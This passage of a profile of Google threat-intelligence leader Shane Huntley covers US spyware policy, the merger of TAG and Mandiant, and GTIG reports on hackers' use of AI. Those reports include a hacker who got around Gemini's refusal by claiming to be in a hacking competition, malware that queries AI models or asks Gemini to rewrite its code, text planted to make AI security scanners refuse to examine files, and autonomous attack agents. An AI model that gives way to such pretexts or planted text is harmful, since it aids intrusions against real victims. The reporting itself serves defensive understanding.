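Huntley first asked American intelligence agencies to treat spyware vendors as seriously as other advanced hackers. The House Intelligence Committee was already receptive. A week earlier it had approved a bill to give the president and the agencies more power to punish vendors and ban contracts with them, according to CyberScoop's *House Intel Chairman vows to put ‘greater emphasis’ on fighting spyware*. The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, was worried about espionage as well as the targeting of dissidents, because spyware had been found on the phones of 11 American officials working in Uganda. How high a priority the agencies now give the vendors is not public.

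On 27 March 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that partly met the proposal for a full ban on federal purchases. The order restricts the government's use of commercial spyware that endangers national security or that foreign actors have misused to violate human rights. Agencies could still buy products that met neither condition, and Fortune (2024) noted an exception for "extraordinary circumstances".

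The order did not stop Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) from signing a $2 million contract at the end of Biden's term with Paragon Solutions, an Israeli company whose Graphite spyware can read encrypted messages without a click from the target. The government quickly paused the contract, and the Trump administration revived it in autumn 2025, according to an NPR story carried by LAist. On 1 April 2026 ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told lawmakers that he had approved the use of commercial spyware against fentanyl traffickers and foreign terrorist organisations. Spyware vendors defend their trade in the same way. The order was meant to exclude spyware with a record like Graphite's, which had already been found on journalists' phones (CyberScoop, 2026).

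It is unclear whether ICE still has the tool. A procurement notice shows that the Paragon contract closed on 20 January 2026, more than two months before Lyons wrote his letter. The Department of Homeland Security told NPR (2026) that ICE had signed no other contract with Paragon, but would not say whether ICE could still use Paragon's tools through a third party.

That silence is also relevant to Huntley's request that the United States review and disclose its own past use of spyware, which Google repeated in *Buying Spying*. ICE has since withheld details of its spyware purchase. Lyons took almost six months to answer the lawmakers and did not name the product, according to NPR reporting carried by Michigan Public (2026). When 404 Media sued for the Paragon contract, ICE blacked out nearly all of it, including the notes describing the software's features. In July 2026 Gary Peters, the senior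 Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, was still demanding to know why ICE had bought the spyware, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*.

Huntley also wanted stricter transparency rules for the surveillance industry inside the United States. Google was still asking for these in 2024, and there has been little sign of them since. Federal policy may instead enlarge the private hacking business. *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (Larson, 2026) reported in August 2026 on a White House memorandum intended to let American businesses spy on or sabotage certain foreign actors. The memorandum gave few details.

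The United States put NSO and Candiru on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2021 and later sanctioned Intellexa. In February 2024 it restricted travel by people involved in the misuse of spyware. Scott-Railton said the blacklisting had frightened off investors and sent NSO into a "tailspin". But NSO survived, and in December 2023 TAG caught an NSO customer using a zero-day in Chrome. Charrier and colleagues reported that Intellexa had also adapted and was still supplying "extremely capable spyware".

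Huntley's last request was for the United States to lead a diplomatic effort, because he argued that no government could do much about an international market alone. In March 2023 the United States joined ten other governments in a statement against the misuse of commercial spyware. Britain and France then took the lead and launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring governments, companies and campaigners together. In April 2025 the process produced a code of practice for states, which the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) describes as "voluntary and non-binding". Panagiotopoulos (2026) counted 27 signatories in July 2026, and cited a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries had bought hacking tools or services of this kind.

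The code asks states to use these tools responsibly, but an article in Lawfare objected that the process had no clear measure of responsible use and could push the trade underground. The Record reported criticism that the companies taking part did not sell the kind of products that governments use against exiles and dissidents. Britain and France are now working on guidelines for the industry. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* found little evidence that any signatory had changed its behaviour. Spyware companies still had offices or infrastructure in seven of the signatory countries, including the United States, France, Germany and Italy.

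## The merger with Mandiant and Huntley's views on AI, 2024 to 2026

When Huntley testified about spyware in July 2022, Google was already buying Mandiant, and it completed the purchase that September. In May 2024 Google launched Google Threat Intelligence, a paid service that gives customers much of the information that Mandiant, VirusTotal and Google's own teams have about attackers. By the end of that year, TAG and Mandiant's intelligence analysts had merged to form GTIG. Google doesn't seem to have announced a date for the merger, but Huntley gave a talk in Tokyo in 2024 as a senior director of GTIG.

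Sandra Joyce, a vice president who came from Mandiant, heads the organisation. She and its chief analyst, John Hultquist, also from Mandiant, usually speak for it in public. Huntley became chief technology officer sometime between the Tokyo talk and May 2026, when *AI is industrialising cybercrime* (Jain, 2026) referred to him by that title.

### Two views of the same attackers

TAG's knowledge comes mainly from protecting Google's users. The team sees an enormous number of attempted attacks, most of which fail, but it usually loses sight of an attacker who gets into another company's network. Mandiant's clients call it after a break-in, and its investigators work out how the intruders got in and what they took. Mandiant's annual report for 2025 drew on more than 450,000 hours of such investigations, according to Joyce (2025) in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*. Mandiant's view is also incomplete,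 because it covers only organisations that noticed an intrusion and could pay for help.

Google can now also gather information about hackers from their use of Gemini, its AI model. The February 2026 issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a regular report on hackers' use of AI, describes an unidentified group that used Gemini to look for email addresses and account details. Shortly afterwards, GTIG saw the group send phishing emails to all of those accounts in a campaign that focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

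### Renaming the hackers

The two teams had also been using different names for the same hackers. Mandiant used the name APT28 for the Russian group that phished 14,000 Gmail users in 2021, while TAG used FROZENLAKE. Mandiant called Sandworm APT44, and TAG called it FROZENBARENTS. Analysts had to establish that two sets of records described the same people before they could combine them.

On 24 July 2026, more than a year and a half after the merger, GTIG began replacing both schemes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) gives each group a two-word name. The second word shows the group's origin or type: RELIC for Russia, CASTLE for China, ION for Iran, NEPTUNE for North Korea and COMET for criminals. The first word often keeps part of an older name, so APT28 became LAKE RELIC and Sandworm became SANDWORM RELIC. If a group has no suitable older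 name, a computer picks a random word and analysts check it. APT31 and APT35, which Huntley identified in 2020 as phishing the American presidential campaigns, are now TIDE CASTLE and RICH ION.

GTIG started with several dozen of the most active groups. It still gives activity a provisional number early in an investigation. This is sensible because the second word of a name usually commits Google to an attribution, and Google would have to change the name if it later settled on a different country.

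The system makes work easier inside Google, but outsiders must learn another set of names. In *Google has a new way of talking about the latest cyber threats*, Amir (2026) told readers to expect "a whole load of crazy new names". The security company CrowdStrike had long used "Bear" for Russian groups and "Panda" for Chinese ones, which is why many people know APT28 as Fancy Bear. Google has kept the old names searchable. GTIG points out that no two companies see the same attacks, so their definitions of a group rarely match exactly. That is a good reason for companies to keep separate names for individual groups, but it doesn't explain why Google needed its own word for Russia.

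### Huntley's forecast

In Tokyo, Huntley argued that attackers had so far enjoyed an "overwhelming advantage", because defenders must protect everything while an attacker needs only one weakness. He thought AI could change this for three reasons. Google and other technology companies hold vast amounts of security data that they can use with AI. AI also makes advanced defence possible for organisations that could not manage it before. Finally, automated protection built into widely used platforms works around the clock, even for an organisation with no security staff.

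Nikkei Asia's account of the talk, *Google's Approach to Security in the Age of AI*, is a sponsored article. In the headline, Huntley predicts that AI "will flip" the attackers' advantage, but in the text he says only that the balance of power "may change" and that he tends to be optimistic.

Huntley supported his case with Google's own results. Gmail blocks 99.9 percent of spam and phishing, and AI had improved the company's detection of malware by 70 percent. Neither figure is much evidence about the balance between attack and defence. The article doesn't give the detection rate before the 70 percent improvement, so readers can't tell how much malware still got through. Google had been using AI in security for more than 20 years, according to the article, and attackers kept their advantage for most of that time.

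By May 2026 Huntley described a more even contest between attackers and defenders. "We are in an arms race," he told a business publication, as quoted in The Mainstream's *AI-driven cyberattacks are becoming faster and harder to detect*. He said AI was letting both sides work faster and at greater scale, and called it an "acceleration force" behind existing threats. Jain reported him as saying that cybercrime had become efficient and industrialised before AI arrived, and that AI was speeding up the trend.

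The two statements are compatible, because in 2024 Huntley was talking about where AI might lead, and in 2026 about what it was already doing. But in the later quotations he doesn't predict which side will gain more.

### What hackers have done with AI

GTIG's reports are the best public evidence on both statements, but they are not Huntley's work. GTIG signs most of them collectively, and the November 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* lists Aurora Blum, Kelli Vanderlee, Jess Xia and David Mainor as its authors.

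According to the first of these reports, in January 2025, government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini much as other people do, to look things up, write text and fix code. Joyce said the groups had gained productivity but no novel capabilities, and called much of the public discussion overly alarmist. TechTarget reported that Chinese hackers used Gemini to research targets and ways to get deeper into networks, while North Koreans also asked about cryptocurrency and the South Korean military. Some hackers tried well-known tricks to get around Gemini's safety controls, but failed.

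GTIG saw little Russian use of Gemini, but in June 2025 it found APT28 using malware against Ukraine that sent requests to Qwen, a Chinese AI model hosted by another company. The model wrote commands for collecting documents and information about the computer, and the malware ran them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, called this GTIG's first sighting of malware that queried an AI model during a real operation. The case exposed a weakness in the January findings, which came largely from watching Gemini and could not cover what hackers did with other companies' models.

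The November report listed five kinds of malware with new AI features. Hackers had used three in real operations, and the other two were experimental. One experimental program attracted attention because its author wanted it to evade antivirus software by having Gemini keep rewriting the program's code. The author had switched off the self-rewriting function in the version GTIG examined, and the program could not yet break into anything.

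By then, some attempts to get around Gemini's safety controls were working. A hacker linked to China asked for help with a compromised system and was refused, then got useful advice by pretending to be in a hacking competition. An Iranian state group revealed the address of its control server and an encryption key when it asked Gemini for help with a script that contained them. Google used this information to disrupt the campaign.

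In February 2026, GTIG reported that it still had not seen government-backed hackers or influence operators achieve a breakthrough with AI. One Chinese group was using Gemini several days a week, and APT31 had asked it to plan tests of specific American targets. Much of the report covered private companies and researchers who were sending Gemini large numbers of prompts to copy its abilities into their own models, which threatens Google's business more than its users' security. One such campaign used more than 100,000 prompts.

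#### The first AI-built zero-day exploit

The May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported the first zero-day exploit that GTIG believed attackers had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale against a popular tool for managing computer systems. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, but the attackers still needed a valid password. GTIG told the tool's maker about the flaw and may have stopped the criminals from using it.

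GTIG had "high confidence" that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, although it didn't think the model was Gemini. The code looked like a textbook example, with long explanations and an invented severity score for the flaw, which is good evidence that AI wrote it. The evidence that AI found the flaw is weaker, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit. GTIG argued that AI helped find it because the flaw was a mistake in the software's logic, which AI models are good at spotting and traditional scanning tools tend to miss.

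States were also interested in using AI to exploit software flaws. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check that exploits for them worked. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, to search for and verify weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform.

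AI had made less difference to influence operations. In both February and May, GTIG said that operators had used Gemini to produce articles and other material, but that it had not found any of it in circulation. Elsewhere it found videos in which a pro-Russian campaign had probably used AI to imitate the voices of real journalists. The campaign had long been faking news videos, and AI improved its existing method.

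#### Agents take over more of the work

In April 2026 Joyce was still saying that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale had not been widely seen (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). In September GTIG described a case that came closer to such an attack. An attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a team of AI agents there. The agents scanned other targets, collected login details and fixed problems as they arose.

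Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, reported that the attacker compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. CyberInsider reported instead that the attacker took six hours to build and launch the operation. In either case, the attacker used familiar techniques at a new speed. GTIG had not seen anyone use AI to run an entire attack on a real target, from the discovery of a zero-day to its use. A Chinese espionage group had tried to design an agent for the early stages of a break-in, but got no further than trying to build it.

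Two months later GTIG announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Its main example was an AI system found on an exposed server. The system studied software updates to see which flaws they fixed, then created attacks on computers whose owners had not yet installed them. The server held data stolen from victims, and its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Other hackers used a second AI system in intrusions against targets that included the American aerospace sector, and a third to scan organisations across Asia.

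GTIG's analysts placed the threat from autonomous attacks at "Stage 5", at which AI carries out several stages of an attack and at least one human operator is still involved. Mancini (2026), in The Hill, quoted a Google statement that hackers were now building such attacks "all without human involvement", but this is best read as a claim about particular steps. A person still sets up the system and decides what to do with the results, but no longer has to direct each step.

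Criminals were behind the zero-day exploit in May and the mass theft of credentials reported in September, but spies usually try harder to stay hidden, so these cases don't show that criminals are ahead of governments in using AI. One of the main discoveries in each of GTIG's September and November reports came from servers that their operators had left exposed, a mistake that a careful intelligence agency is less likely to make. Riley also reported that a group linked to China had probably been running AI models inside cloud systems it had broken into. Commercial AI companies can't see prompts to those models, so Google will learn less from monitoring Gemini as hackers get better at running their own.

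### Has AI helped defenders more?

Google has evidence that AI helps with defensive work. Joyce reported in 2025 that staff wrote incident summaries 51 percent faster with AI, and that reviewers rated the AI-assisted summaries higher without knowing which they were. An internal tool also gave analysts an overview of thousands of event records in minutes instead of hours. In May 2026 Google DeepMind's Manish Gupta said that AI agents had cut some investigations from 30 minutes to 60 seconds, according to The Tribune's *Shadow AI bigger threat than hackers as cyberattacks accelerate in AI era*.

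These measures show how quickly defenders work, but not that fewer attacks succeed, and attackers are getting faster too. Gupta said the average time between a fix for a flaw and the first attack using it had fallen to minus seven days, meaning attacks began, on average, a week before the fix. He took this to mean that exploitation routinely comes before the fix. An average can't establish that, because a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months would pull it down far.

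The strongest defensive results have come from finding and fixing flaws. Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google built to search for unknown flaws, helped to find one that hackers were about to use, and GTIG stopped them first. Another agent, CodeMender, writes fixes automatically. If defenders can find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them, they gain an advantage that attackers can't easily match. But each new fix shows attackers where to look, and the system in GTIG's November report took advantage of the delay between when a fix is released and when it is installed. Writing fixes faster doesn't help an organisation that takes weeks to install them.

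Huntley's third reason for optimism, automated protection on big platforms, has held up best. When hackers made an Android backdoor that used Gemini to navigate the phone's screen, Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it, and Play Protect now blocks the known versions automatically. The first reason, better data, is weaker than it was in 2024 because hackers can use models that Google doesn't control. The second, that AI would bring advanced defence to weaker organisations, has the least support. GTIG's findings suggest that AI has also let criminals with little technical skill attempt more. Some attackers have started to target defenders' AI too. Riley described malware containing text probably meant to make AI security scanners refuse to examine it.

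So far, Huntley's 2026 description fits the evidence better than his 2024 forecast. According to Matthews, Hultquist said in November that most attackers were still going after known, unfixed problems, "just with much greater speed and scale".

Hultquist argued that defenders would have to "embrace agentic defense" or risk falling behind, and Google promoted its own agentic product, Google AI Threat Defense, alongside his warning. Google Cloud also tells customers that people working at human speed can't keep up with automated threats, though they should still manage the AI agents. Google may be right, but it sells the products it recommends. If most attackers are still exploiting known problems, as Hultquist said, organisations could stop many attacks by fixing those problems sooner, with or without AI agents.
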